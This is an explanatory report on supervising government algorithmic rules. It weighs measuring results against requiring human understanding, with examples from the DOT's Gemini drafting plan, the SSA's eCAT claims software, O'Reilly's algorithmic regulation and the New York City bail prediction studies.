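# Can Measuring Results Replace Understanding the Rules When Governments Use Algorithms?

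## Government rules that people cannot read

Public bodies use software to help make many of their decisions about people. A speed camera records a car, and a system sends the fine to its owner. An examiner decides a claim for disability benefit by filling in a sequence of screens. An immigration officer receives a recommendation from software on whether to detain someone. Each of these involves an *algorithmic rule*, a software-run procedure that decides or influences how a public body treats people.

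There are two broad views on how to supervise such rules. One is that supervisors should measure results by counting errors, seeing who suffers them and checking whether the programme achieves its purpose, and leave the inner workings to engineers. This report calls that *measurement-based oversight*. The other is that officials, courts and citizens have to understand the rules themselves, because people cannot contest a rule that nobody can understand, and courts cannot review it. Some philosophers, including John Danaher, also argue that the legitimacy of public power depends on people's ability to understand how officials exercise it.

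Many algorithmic rules are *opaque*, meaning that people cannot follow them. If people could, the two views would rarely conflict, because supervisors could both read the rules and measure their results. Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. Publishing a secret formula helps if secrecy was the obstacle, but it does little to make a formula with thousands of interacting parts easier to follow.

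### Three kinds of algorithmic rule

The oldest kind of algorithmic rule is hand-coded. A programmer turns a law or policy into explicit instructions, such as issuing a citation to the registered owner if a car's measured speed is above the limit. Penney and Schneier (2023) point out in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* that even this simple arrangement shifts a burden onto the owner, who counts as guilty until he or she names another driver. Hand-coded rules can grow long and tangled, but a person wrote every line and could in principle explain its purpose.

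A *learned model* is a rule whose content a computer derived from past data. Selbst and Barocas (2018) explain in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that developers give a pattern-recognition algorithm many examples, and the algorithm uncovers relationships in the data that may serve as a basis for decisions. A benefits agency might supply ten years of claims, each marked to show whether investigators found a false statement. The algorithm then produces a formula that gives every new claim a risk score. People choose the data, what to predict and the learning method, but nobody writes the formula, and it may rest on relationships that nobody would have thought to look for.

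The newest kind is the rule that a machine writes in ordinary language. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can draft a regulation or the guidance that goes with it. People can read the result, and officials apply it like any other regulation, but readers cannot tell from the text whether a person weighed each provision before including it. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) lists the ways such tools could be used in making US federal regulations: picking subjects for new rules, drafting the text and its preamble, finding patterns in data to support legal and policy judgments, and answering public comments. Skerry wrote the memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes all of these uses, but the list is a fair guide to where language models might be used.

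Real systems mix hand-written code with learned models. A speed camera may apply a hand-coded rule to a number plate that a learned model has read, and programmers may hand-code a regulation that a language model drafted.

### Where the opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine Thinks* (2016) provides the standard classification of opacity. It separates three forms: intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work. Selbst and Barocas adapted this list, and their version shows that little of the problem is unique to computers.

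Secrecy can cover a system's existence or only how it works. In 1973, a US government committee set out the principle that no system of records about people should exist in secret. Even when people know about a system, its owner may withhold the details to protect a trade secret or to stop people from adjusting their answers to get a better result. Breathalyzers have long been an example. Penney and Schneier report that US courts have found serious flaws in the devices and their software, but that defendants struggle to get access to the source code, and the few who get it have usually fought for years. An agency can keep a paper procedure secret just as easily. A legislature or court can end this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

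Even after a government discloses its source code, lack of expertise remains a barrier. Claimants who cannot program will not understand the code, and those who can may not understand much of it, because large programs are hard to follow from their text alone. The remedy is to hire people with the training to interpret it, which requires money and institutions.

Complexity is harder to fix. Selbst and Barocas use *inscrutability* to describe rules "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They name four mathematical properties that affect whether rules are inscrutable, and the benefits agency's risk score can illustrate each one.

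- *Linearity.* In a linear model, every extra 100 euros of undeclared income adds the same number of points. In a nonlinear one the next 100 euros may add far more than the last.
- *Monotonicity.* If more undeclared income always raises the score, or at least never lowers it, a person can reason about the direction of a change. If the score rises, falls and rises again, that is no longer possible.
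- *Continuity.* Small changes in the facts normally produce small changes in the score. A discontinuous model has sudden jumps, so that one more day of late filing might double it.
- *Dimensionality.* This is the number of variables. A person can draw a model with two variables on paper and picture one with three dimensions. A model with 80 variables contains 3,160 pairs that might interact, before anyone considers groups of three.

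Selbst and Barocas borrow a test of understanding from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A person understands a model if they can work through it in their head, from a set of facts to the right output. Partial understanding also counts, such as knowing how the score changes when income changes and everything else stays the same. They concede that this is a thin notion of understanding because it leaves out why the model behaves as it does. Still, someone who cannot do even this much is unlikely to understand the model more deeply.

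Rules can also be unreadable because there are too many of them. Even if every sentence is plain and nothing is secret or mathematical, the whole may be longer than anyone can read. Tax law came close to this even without computers. Volume is a separate problem because the remedies for the other sources don't solve it. Disclosing a million plain sentences doesn't help a reader who has no time to read them, and an expert reads only somewhat faster than a layperson.

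A model can be simple enough for anyone to follow and still make no sense. Selbst and Barocas call such a model *nonintuitive*, and the distinction matters a good deal to the dispute between measuring and understanding. In an example they take from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, police can tell which group in a park is likely to cause trouble from the members' hairstyles or how far apart they walk. Anyone could apply that rule, but without an explanation of how hairstyle or spacing is connected to trouble, people do not know whether to accept the rule or object to it.

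People normally judge a rule by intuition once they know what it is. They would find it reasonable to refuse benefit to claimants with large savings, for example, but not to claimants with long surnames. But machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have guessed, and people cannot judge those patterns by intuition. Selbst and Barocas argue that insisting on causes rather than correlations does not help, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. They propose that people try to understand how the model was developed rather than its formula, by asking which alternatives the developers considered, what constraints they worked under, and whether they documented their choices with care.

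### Law as a catalogue of individual commands

The most extreme version of a rule that nobody can read is still a proposal. *The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2015) starts from lawmakers' old choice between a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour, and a loose standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Drivers know exactly what the rule requires, but the lawmaker has to settle its content in advance, and it will fit some situations badly. The standard fits every situation, but drivers learn what it requires only when a court applies it afterwards.

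Casey and Niblett expect prediction and communication technology to remove this choice through the *microdirective*, a machine-generated command that tells one person what the law requires in one situation.

1. The legislature enacts a goal. For roads, it might be to keep deaths as low as possible without lengthening journeys by more than a stated amount.
2. A machine translates the goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, one for every foreseeable scenario. It would predict the consequences of different speeds for each combination of road, weather, traffic, vehicle and driver, and store the speed that serves the goal best.
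3. When a person faces a legal choice, the machine selects the matching entry and sends it. The driver sees "82" on the dashboard, and on the same road in the rain an hour later sees "64".

The command is as clear as a rule and fits the circumstances as well as a standard does, and the law can adapt without a new statute or judgment. Casey and Niblett's paper circulated in November 2015 and appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2017, several years before language models made the idea of machines writing law seem less remote.

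Under this scheme, the driver understands the command completely, but nobody understands the catalogue, and the driver cannot find out why the number was 64 and not 70. People wrote only the goal, and they had to make it precise enough for a computer to use, which means deciding how many minutes of delay are worth one life. A legislature that governed this way could still count deaths and journey times each year and change the goal if it disliked the totals. It would ordinarily supervise by measuring results, because it would have little else to go on.

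Penney and Schneier find this prospect frightening, mainly because of the volume of law involved. Microdirectives for countless scenarios, each an authoritative finding of law produced by an opaque process, would form a body of law that grows without limit. Someone accused of disobeying a directive would have to find and analyse all the directives relevant to the case to challenge the machine-generated interpretation of the law. Courts would have to ensure that similar cases received similar commands, and it is unclear how they could. Penney and Schneier also fear the surveillance that enforcement would require, and that constant personal instructions from the authorities would make people less willing to speak and act freely.

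Their present-day example is the takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US statute. Copyright holders' software scans the internet and automatically sends notices telling a particular recipient to remove particular material. This shows that machines can issue tailored legal demands on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence about machine-made law, because the notices come mostly from private parties and Congress wrote the statute in the usual way.

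Defenders of microdirectives can reasonably reply that existing law is also too large for anyone to read, and that a driver learns less from "reasonable care" than from a number on a dashboard. That seems right for people who want to obey the law, but it does not help those who want to contest it. A court that applies a standard at least explains its decision, and the next litigant can argue with the explanation. Penney and Schneier do not reject automation altogether. They would legally require that people be able to understand and explain automated systems, keep overly complex ones out of legal settings, and confine personalised enforcement to areas such as routine administration where fundamental rights are not at stake.

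### Drafting regulations with Gemini

Governments can start using machines to write rules even if no legislature adopts microdirectives. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on department records and interviews with six staff members. The department's regulations cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals, among other things.

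More than 100 employees watched a demonstration in December 2025. According to people who attended, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, the public filing in which an agency sets out a regulation it plans to make. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter was not very worried that Gemini might invent facts, because staff would check its output.

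Writing a complex regulation has typically taken months or years. According to notes of a leadership meeting in January, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for the White House office that reviews regulations. He said that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He also said "We want good enough" and that the department was "flooding the zone".

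The difficulty is that a draft can take longer to read than to produce. Suppose a draft runs to 60 pages and a careful reader needs two minutes a page. Reading it once then takes two hours, six times as long as producing it, before anyone checks a citation or asks whether a requirement would work on a real pipeline. The department also had fewer people to do the checking. According to ProPublica's account of federal data, it had lost a net total of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys.

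This was evidence of a plan and perhaps of some salesmanship, and some of it came from memory. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing. The one concrete product was a Federal Aviation Administration rule, unpublished at the time, which a staff member said the department had drafted with AI. ProPublica did not identify the rule.

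Later developments have been less dramatic than the January meeting would suggest. In July, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) described growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (SEJ, 2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' extract from an August Bloomberg story by Stephen Lee, describes agencies using AI to analyze public comments on proposed rules. The Department of Transportation was using AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a tool that judged whether each commenter supported a proposal, opposed it or was neutral. Former officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with such help, because agencies have a legal duty to show reasoned decision-making.

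The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is an internal order dated 26 August, although its effective date still reads "JULY XX". It requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate AI results that go into a "final DOT action document", which would presumably include a final regulation. It also requires generative AI prompts and outputs to be deleted automatically after seven days, and staff must first copy any official records into a proper records system. A judge or citizen who asks in 2028 why a clause says what it says may therefore find the AI exchange that produced it only if someone in 2026 recognised it as a record and saved it within seven days.

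This shows a new kind of opacity in a rule that anyone can read, though it doesn't prove that the department has issued a bad regulation. The process for making US regulations relies on writing. An agency publishes a proposal, people send comments, and the agency answers them. Skerry quotes the legal writer Tara Aida, who says the law ends up "treating the written word as a proxy for intellectual engagement". When writing was slow, a long and well-argued document was decent evidence that someone had thought about the subject. The same document is much weaker evidence when software drafts the proposal and sorts the replies.

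### Software between the examiner and the regulation

The Social Security Administration, which runs the main US disability benefits, provides a less conspicuous example with older technology. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes the agency's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT), which examiners must use when they first decide a disability claim. A regulation sets five steps for that decision, and eCAT does not change them. Examiners work through a series of screens and required fields, and the program then generates a standard document that becomes the agency's official explanation. If the claimant appeals, this document is a key part of what administrative judges and federal courts see.

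The order of the screens and the options on each one affect how examiners reason. Talbert's main evidence is a change in version 9.0 that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. That rule is one of the agency's published rules for combining a claimant's medical limits with age, education and work experience. The agency made the change by reconfiguring the software, without amending the regulation. A court that reads the resulting file will not find the blocked line of reasoning, and cannot tell from the file whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option.

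Talbert, a data scientist and Army Reserve officer, makes this argument in an opinion essay, and the agency could answer it. The word "inadvertently" suggests that examiners had been using the rule by mistake, in which case the block may have brought practice closer to the regulation. Talbert accepts that another example is analytically stronger. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whether to detain people, and at some point it removed "release" from the possible recommendations. One study that Talbert cites estimated that this halved the number of releases. There too, an agency changed a program's settings without going through the public procedure for changing a rule.

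Talbert would require that procedure only when a software tool meets three conditions: its use is mandatory in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests; its structure limits lines of reasoning that the law permits; and that structure carries over into the record that courts review. He would then have agencies disclose how the program opens and closes options, and seek public comment before important changes. He does not ask them to disclose the source code, because a claimant gains more from learning that an option has disappeared than from reading 100,000 lines of code.

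Both examples show that opacity does not require advanced technology. Talbert describes eCAT as a set of forms, with conditions attached, that any examiner can operate. It is opaque because outsiders cannot see a choice that someone made about the forms.

### What there is to understand and what there is to measure

"Understanding" has meant several things in these cases, and "measuring" could too. An example helps separate these meanings. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year and uses a machine-learning model to choose which to investigate. The model flags 500, and investigators find errors in 300 of them and nothing wrong in the other 200.

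| Object | The question | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rule | Which facts lead the system to which results? | Varying income and a recent move raise the score, and the office investigates any claim above 70. |
| Understanding the case | Why did this person get this result? | One claimant scored 74, mainly because her monthly earnings varied. |
| Understanding the design | Why did people choose this goal, these data and this rule? | Managers wanted to recover overpayments, and old investigation files were the cheapest data to hand. |
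| Measuring accuracy | How often does the result match the truth? | 300 of the 500 flagged claims contained an error. |
| Measuring the distribution of errors | On whom do the mistakes fall? | 120 of the 200 people wrongly flagged work irregular hours, though such people make only a fifth of all claims. |
| Measuring the effect of the policy | What changed because the office uses this rule? | Overpayments may have fallen, and some people with a good claim may have stopped applying. |

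A person can have one kind of understanding without the others. The claimant with 74 points may receive a fair account of her own case even though no one at the office could state the whole rule. Ohm's police officers know their rule perfectly without knowing why it works. Anyone can read a regulation that Gemini drafted, but the design choices behind it may have been lost with the deleted prompts. An eCAT file gives reasons for the individual decision but omits the design choice that removed an alternative. When someone demands that a system be "explainable", it is therefore worth asking which of the three kinds of understanding they want.

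Similarly, a good result on one measurement does not guarantee a good result on the others. An office could improve its accuracy from 300 correct flags to 400 and still place nearly all the remaining mistakes on people with irregular hours. It could be accurate and even-handed but still do harm overall if fear of investigation kept eligible people from claiming. Accuracy is usually the easiest of the three to compute, though the office in the example knows nothing about errors in the 9,500 claims it never examined. The effect of the policy is the hardest because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule.

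Before the office can count errors, it must decide what an error is. If it counts only overpayments, a claimant who was underpaid for years will appear in its statistics as a correct result, and more measurement of the same kind will not reveal the mistake. That decision is part of the design, and a supervisor who relies on the figures needs to know who made it and why.

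## The case for judging rules by their measured results

Supporters of measurement-based oversight accept that someone has to decide what counts as a good result. They claim that once a government has decided this openly, supervisors learn more by checking whether a rule achieves that result than by reading the rule. They also think governments do far too little of this checking, even for rules on paper.

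### A feedback loop for government

Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and investor, set out an influential version of this view in *Open Data and Algorithmic Regulation*, a chapter of the 2013 book *Beyond Transparency*. He begins with regulation in a broad sense, which includes car electronics that control the fuel mixture, card companies that block fraudulent charges, and mail systems that filter out spam. He finds that these systems have four features in common.

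1. The people in charge have a deep understanding of the outcome they want.
2. They measure in real time whether they are getting it.
3. Algorithms, by which he means sets of rules, make adjustments as new data arrive.
4. Every so often, someone analyses more deeply whether the algorithms themselves are correct and perform as expected.

Laws would state goals, rights and limits broadly enough to last for generations. Regulators would treat regulations like program code, updating them continually to meet the goals in the law.

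O'Reilly complains that governments usually concentrate on the rules and forget the outcome. A former chief information officer of Honolulu told him that colleagues had rejected his changes, saying they were against the law. When he asked to see the law, it turned out to be a regulation, and the regulation turned out to be a policy that somebody had set twenty years before. O'Reilly also heard of a government job-search site for veterans that cost $5 million a year and had "a couple of hundred" users, so it cost roughly $25,000 per user. He asked a senior official whether anyone routinely calculated the cost per user of government websites, and the official said it would be a good idea. Anyone can see this site's problem from its cost per user, without reading its code.

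O'Reilly's best example from government is the central bank, which manages the money supply to influence interest rates, inflation and the wider economy. Many people would like the bank to act sooner or later than it does, but he thinks most of them accept the arrangement. The bank has a clear goal, everyone can see from the data whether it is meeting that goal, and it adjusts when it misses.

That list has only three parts because O'Reilly leaves out the periodic deeper analysis. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, also reduce his scheme to a clear outcome, measurement and adjustment, and point out that engineers require the same three things of any feedback-control system. A thermostat, for example, will leave a room cold if someone mounts its thermometer above a radiator, even though its reading stays on target. More readings from the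 same thermometer will never reveal the fault, so somebody has to inspect how the device works. O'Reilly's fourth step, the deeper analysis, is an inspection of this kind, so his scheme already includes more than monitoring, though he does not say how much of the rule the inspectors would have to understand.

### Four tests for a black box

In a 2016 essay, O'Reilly turned to black boxes, systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot. He argued that people can still evaluate algorithms "without knowing the exact rules they follow", and offered four tests:

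- The creators have made clear what outcome they want, and outsiders can verify it.
- Success is measurable.
- The creators' goals match the goals of the people who use the algorithm.
- The algorithm leads both groups to better decisions in the long term.

O'Reilly tries the tests on an aircraft autopilot. Everyone knows what it is for, instruments track altitude, airspeed and position, and nobody on board wants the plane to crash. The tests also expose some disagreements and risks. An airline might save fuel when its passengers would prefer to arrive sooner, and pilots who seldom fly by hand may cope less well when they suddenly have to. Passengers can discuss all of this without knowing anything about the control software, but their safety depends on people who do. O'Reilly himself mentions that after a failure the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, studies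 the causes in depth to prevent a repeat.

Public bodies will find the third test harder than companies do. O'Reilly thinks Google's goals stay close to its users' goals because users who dislike the results will eventually go elsewhere. A benefits claimant who dislikes her risk score has no other office to go to, so elections, appeals and inspections have to supply the pressure that a company gets from its customers.

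O'Reilly also applies the tests to ordinary regulations, and most do badly. Few state their purpose in terms people can easily understand, their results are measured years later if at all, and rules that fail tend to stay in force. A driver who took him from Newark Airport to Manhattan was not licensed to pick up passengers there for the return trip. O'Reilly could not connect that ban with passenger safety, fair prices or lighter traffic, and concluded that such limits served to protect existing taxi companies. This is a strong example for O'Reilly's side because it shows that people can fully understand what a rule requires, as the driver did, without knowing whether it does any good.

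### Results before mechanisms

Doctors have long relied on results that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century without a settled explanation. The most trusted evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the treatment.

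Plausible explanations have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed this was false. In the Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died at higher rates than those not taking them.

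Supporters of measurement apply the same reasoning to software. If a model that nobody can follow makes fewer mistakes than a simple one, choosing the simple one means accepting the extra mistakes. In medicine, critics of the demand for explanation have called the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* defends the preference partly on practical grounds, because clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate black box, and that alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems.

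A more serious objection is that developers often test a learned model on old records, which gives much weaker evidence than a trial. Researchers once trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and it ranked patients with asthma as safer than others. The records were accurate, but hospitals had usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger.

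The defence is that the model correctly predicted what it had learned to predict, which was who dies under normal care. Deciding who needs care is a different task, and nobody should use the model for it without testing it on that task, just as a drug's approval for one disease does not cover another. This is a good answer, but it sets a high standard for governments. An office that appeals to the example of medicine should test what happens when it acts on the scores, which it cannot learn from the model's accuracy on old files. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the medical debate, takes a position between the two sides. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against every medical tool that lacks an explanation.

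### Officials are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people who demand full explanations from software overestimate how well officials explain themselves. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but they justify the decision rather than describe the thinking behind it. Intuition and first impressions also play a part, and people are often wrong about their own motives.

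Psychologists have good evidence for this last point. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people were less likely to help a stranger when others were present. The researchers asked participants about this effect in every way they could think of, but the participants kept insisting that the other people had made no difference. In another experiment, someone asked to go ahead of people about to use a copying machine. For five pages, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when told "I'm in a rush", and 93% when given the empty reason "I have to make copies". For 20 pages, the empty reason worked about as well as no reason. People can therefore accept an explanation that tells them nothing, at least when little is at stake.

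Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations. They want software to meet roughly the same standard as officials, which is to give the main reasons for a decision in a few sentences. They object to going further, as a House of Lords committee did in 2018 when it suggested that developers might have to delay some uses of neural networks until the systems could fully explain their decisions. If an office doesn't use a more accurate system because it fails a test that no official could pass, people with claims before the office get less accurate decisions.

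In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts that humans are opaque but denies that this alone justifies opaque software. Human minds evolved slowly and resemble one another, so their hidden processes are fairly stable and their failures fairly predictable. Software systems learn from different data, have different goals and change quickly. Hill worries about disasters as severe as human extinction, but also about software that discriminates in ways nobody has yet learned to look for. Scale makes the second worry more serious, because a fault in a benefits model can affect every claim in the country, while an official's strange prejudice affects only that official's cases.

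Hill concludes that machines should be more transparent than people. A supporter of measurement could accept his premises but reply that unfamiliar failures call for more testing. Hill also warns that a system may give plausible reasons that disguise how it really works, so the short explanations that Zerilli and colleagues recommend would not solve the problem he raises. Zerilli and colleagues' argument works against people who would reject any software that cannot explain itself perfectly. It is much weaker support for the claim that measuring results is enough, because an official whose reasoning is opaque still has colleagues who think in much the same way and can often guess what went wrong.

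### Running the same case twice

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that investigators can test software in a way they can't test a person, by changing one recorded fact and running the case again. If a woman suspects that an employer rejected her because of her sex, nobody can repeat the interview with a man who has the same history. But the benefits office from the previous section could take the claimant who scored 74, enter steady monthly earnings instead of varying ones, and find that her score drops to 58, below the 70 that triggers an investigation. The office would then know, without reading the formula, that her varying earnings had put her over the threshold.

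Investigators can also examine how people built the system. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the *screener*, the program that scores each person, from the *trainer*, the program that uses data to produce the screener. Whoever sets up the trainer must tell it exactly what to predict. A sales manager may not know why he hired one candidate over another, but if a firm trained a model to predict revenue, that choice is on record and anyone with access can ask whether it was sensible. The argument therefore covers what this report calls understanding the design, as well as counting errors.

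They also claim that nobody can find out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that running it is mathematically necessary. That is true of programs in general, but much of the software governments use is simple. A clerk can work through a ten-line table of points by hand. For a large learned model, people do in practice have to run it to find out what it will do.

Running a case again has two weaknesses. First, changing one fact may describe a person who could not exist. If the claimant really had steady earnings, her working hours and pay dates would probably be different too. If the office leaves those unchanged, her score may stay high and the office may wrongly conclude that irregular work does not matter. Investigators can change several facts together, but they need to study claimants' lives to learn which facts belong together.

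Second, the method depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues want a legal duty to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to make these records available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect. The US Department of Transportation has a rule of deleting AI prompts after seven days, and a rule like that could destroy evidence even if no one intends to hide it.

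### Trusting a record

The philosopher Juan Durán offers a general defence of trust in opaque computation, which he calls *computational reliabilism*. He argues that people can be justified in believing a computer's output if its method gives correct results most of the time and they have good grounds for thinking so. These grounds include tests against known answers, checks that small changes in the assumptions do not overturn the result, a history of successes and failures in use, and the judgment of experts in the field. None of them requires anyone to follow the computation step by step.

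But a method can be reliable for one group and unreliable for another. The benefits office's model was correct for 60% of the 500 claims it flagged. Suppose that 150 of those claimants worked irregular hours, and that the model was wrong about 120 of them. It was then correct for 20% of that group and about 77% of the other flagged claimants. The overall figure would badly mislead a claimant with irregular hours. The office can solve much of this problem by keeping separate records for different groups and updating them as conditions change. But someone first has to think of the right group, and it has to include enough people to give a reliable figure.

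Cary Coglianese, a scholar of administrative law, and David Lehr similarly argue that an agency can meet its legal duty to give reasons for using a learned model without tracing how the model reaches each result. The agency would explain the model's purpose, how people designed it, and what tests show that it performs as intended. They distinguish *fishbowl transparency*, which lets outsiders see what government is doing, from *reasoned transparency*, which requires government to explain why. In their view, the law does not require complete fishbowl transparency.

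This seems a reasonable way to defend adopting a model, but it is less convincing as an answer to the claimant who wants to know why she scored 74. She can learn from an error rate how often the system makes mistakes, but not whether it made one about her. The agency could show her the facts it entered and let her correct them, but even if the facts are right, the rule that turns them into a score might be wrong.

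### Jail decisions in New York City

The best-known evidence for this view comes from bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 to test whether a machine-learning model could make the prediction behind this decision better than judges did. Their model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and used only information that judges had at the hearing.

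Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, a problem called selective labels. The researchers got around it by using the fact that the city assigns cases almost at random within a given courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. They started with the defendants lenient judges had released and had the model pick the riskiest of them to jail as well, until as many were jailed as a stricter judge would have jailed. They could then compare the model's choices with those of the stricter judges.

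In their 2019 paper on discrimination, Kleinberg and colleagues report that New York City could in principle have jailed 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of the jail's inmates, would have benefited most. The figure comes from a simulation on old cases, in which no judge used the model. It also depends on what counts as a bad outcome, since New York judges had to consider whether a defendant would fail to appear in court.

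Later work supports a more modest version of this result. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, allowed for the possibility that judges knew things missing from the files, or cared about things other than risk. They tested whether any private information and any reasonable preferences could explain the decisions of each of the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 of the cases in the sample. At least 20% of these judges, meaning at least five, made decisions that could not be explained this way. They treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. Replacing them with a statistical rule did at least as well as leaving them in place, under a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against time in jail.

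The test depends on an assumption about which facts, such as age or the seriousness of the charge, directly affect a judge's preferences. If the assumption is wrong, some apparent mistakes may be differences in values. This was also not an independent replication, because Ludwig worked on both studies and both used the same data. He was also connected to the University of Chicago Crime Lab's work to build an algorithm for New York City, which the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency supported, as Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge. New York State changed its bail law substantially in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig say that it remains to be seen how far their results apply since then.

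A model can outperform judges on average and still treat equally suitable defendants differently. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than chance. However, economists who examined New York City bail decisions estimated that a sophisticated machine-learning model discriminated against Black defendants, even though its training data did not include race.

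On the whole, this is good evidence that researchers can judge a rule they do not understand. They could make a valid comparison without understanding the decision trees, but only because they understood how the courts assign cases, what judges know and which outcomes are missing from the files.

### What the view needs in order to work

A government that wants to supervise by results needs an agreed outcome. O'Reilly's scheme begins with a deep understanding of the desired outcome, and in 2014 McCormick asked him on Twitter whether "wicked problems", in which people's values conflict, rule that out. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, made the same complaint more harshly in an essay that the P2P Foundation excerpted as *Evgeny Morozov on the dangers of Algorithmic Regulation*. He called the scheme a utopia of "politics without politics", because it treats disagreement as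 something to solve with more data. Two people can accept every number in the bail study and still disagree about how many missed court dates would justify a month in jail. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that algorithms at least quantify such trade-offs, so that people have to choose openly. That improves on leaving the choice to each judge, but someone with the authority to choose still has to do so.

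It also needs a *valid measure*, one that tracks the outcome people care about. Arrest records are a doubtful measure of crime because they also reflect where police looked, and almost any figure can become less accurate once an agency's reputation depends on it. The data must also be *independent*, so that the office running a rule is not the only source of evidence about it. In a 2013 chapter, O'Reilly calls for data that outsiders can audit and, where possible, inspect in public.

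Finally, someone needs the *power to change the rule*. O'Reilly admires how quickly Google changes its rules when it discovers a new kind of spam. He contrasts this with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses algorithms to flag suspicious hedge funds but then has to investigate and negotiate case by case. In government, though, speed is also risky. When the Social Security Administration reconfigured its claims software, it removed a line of reasoning from examiners' screens without amending any regulation. Because an agency that can correct a rule overnight can also introduce a bad one that quickly, supervisors need the authority to suspend a failing rule, and the public needs a chance to object to its replacement.

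## The case for requiring human understanding

People who want officials, courts and citizens to understand algorithmic rules have at least four reasons. They may doubt that a government has the right to enforce rules nobody can understand. They may worry that people cannot obey such rules, or that people cannot dispute them. Or they may object that engineers end up making choices that belong to elected politicians. Critics often group several of these complaints under the word "legitimacy", and *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) objects that they mostly do so without drawing on political philosophers' work on its meaning. It is useful to separate the four arguments because they require different people to understand different things.

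### Legitimacy: the right to enforce an opaque rule

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean government organised around algorithms that limit how people can take part in it. He calls a public decision process legitimate if it has the properties that give it the right to coerce people. He thinks both its results and how it treats people matter, though some philosophers consider only one or the other. A court judged only by its results could mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. But results have to count too, because otherwise nobody could object to a respectful process that reliably led to bad decisions.

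He models his argument on one by the political philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. In Danaher's account, it begins with premises that people who care about results may find hard to reject:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, and people should judge decision procedures by those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know more than others about which outcomes are better and how to reach them.
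3. Procedures are more likely to reach good outcomes, and so to be legitimate, if those people have most or all of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate if experts rule.

Estlund rejects this conclusion. He holds that a government must be able to justify its procedures with reasons people can understand, and experts may be unable to put what they know into such terms.

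Danaher thinks governments could come to favour software for the same reason they might favour experts, because it is faster and more accurate. His own argument is shorter:

1. A legitimate procedure must allow people to participate in it and comprehend it.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore, that reliance threatens legitimacy.

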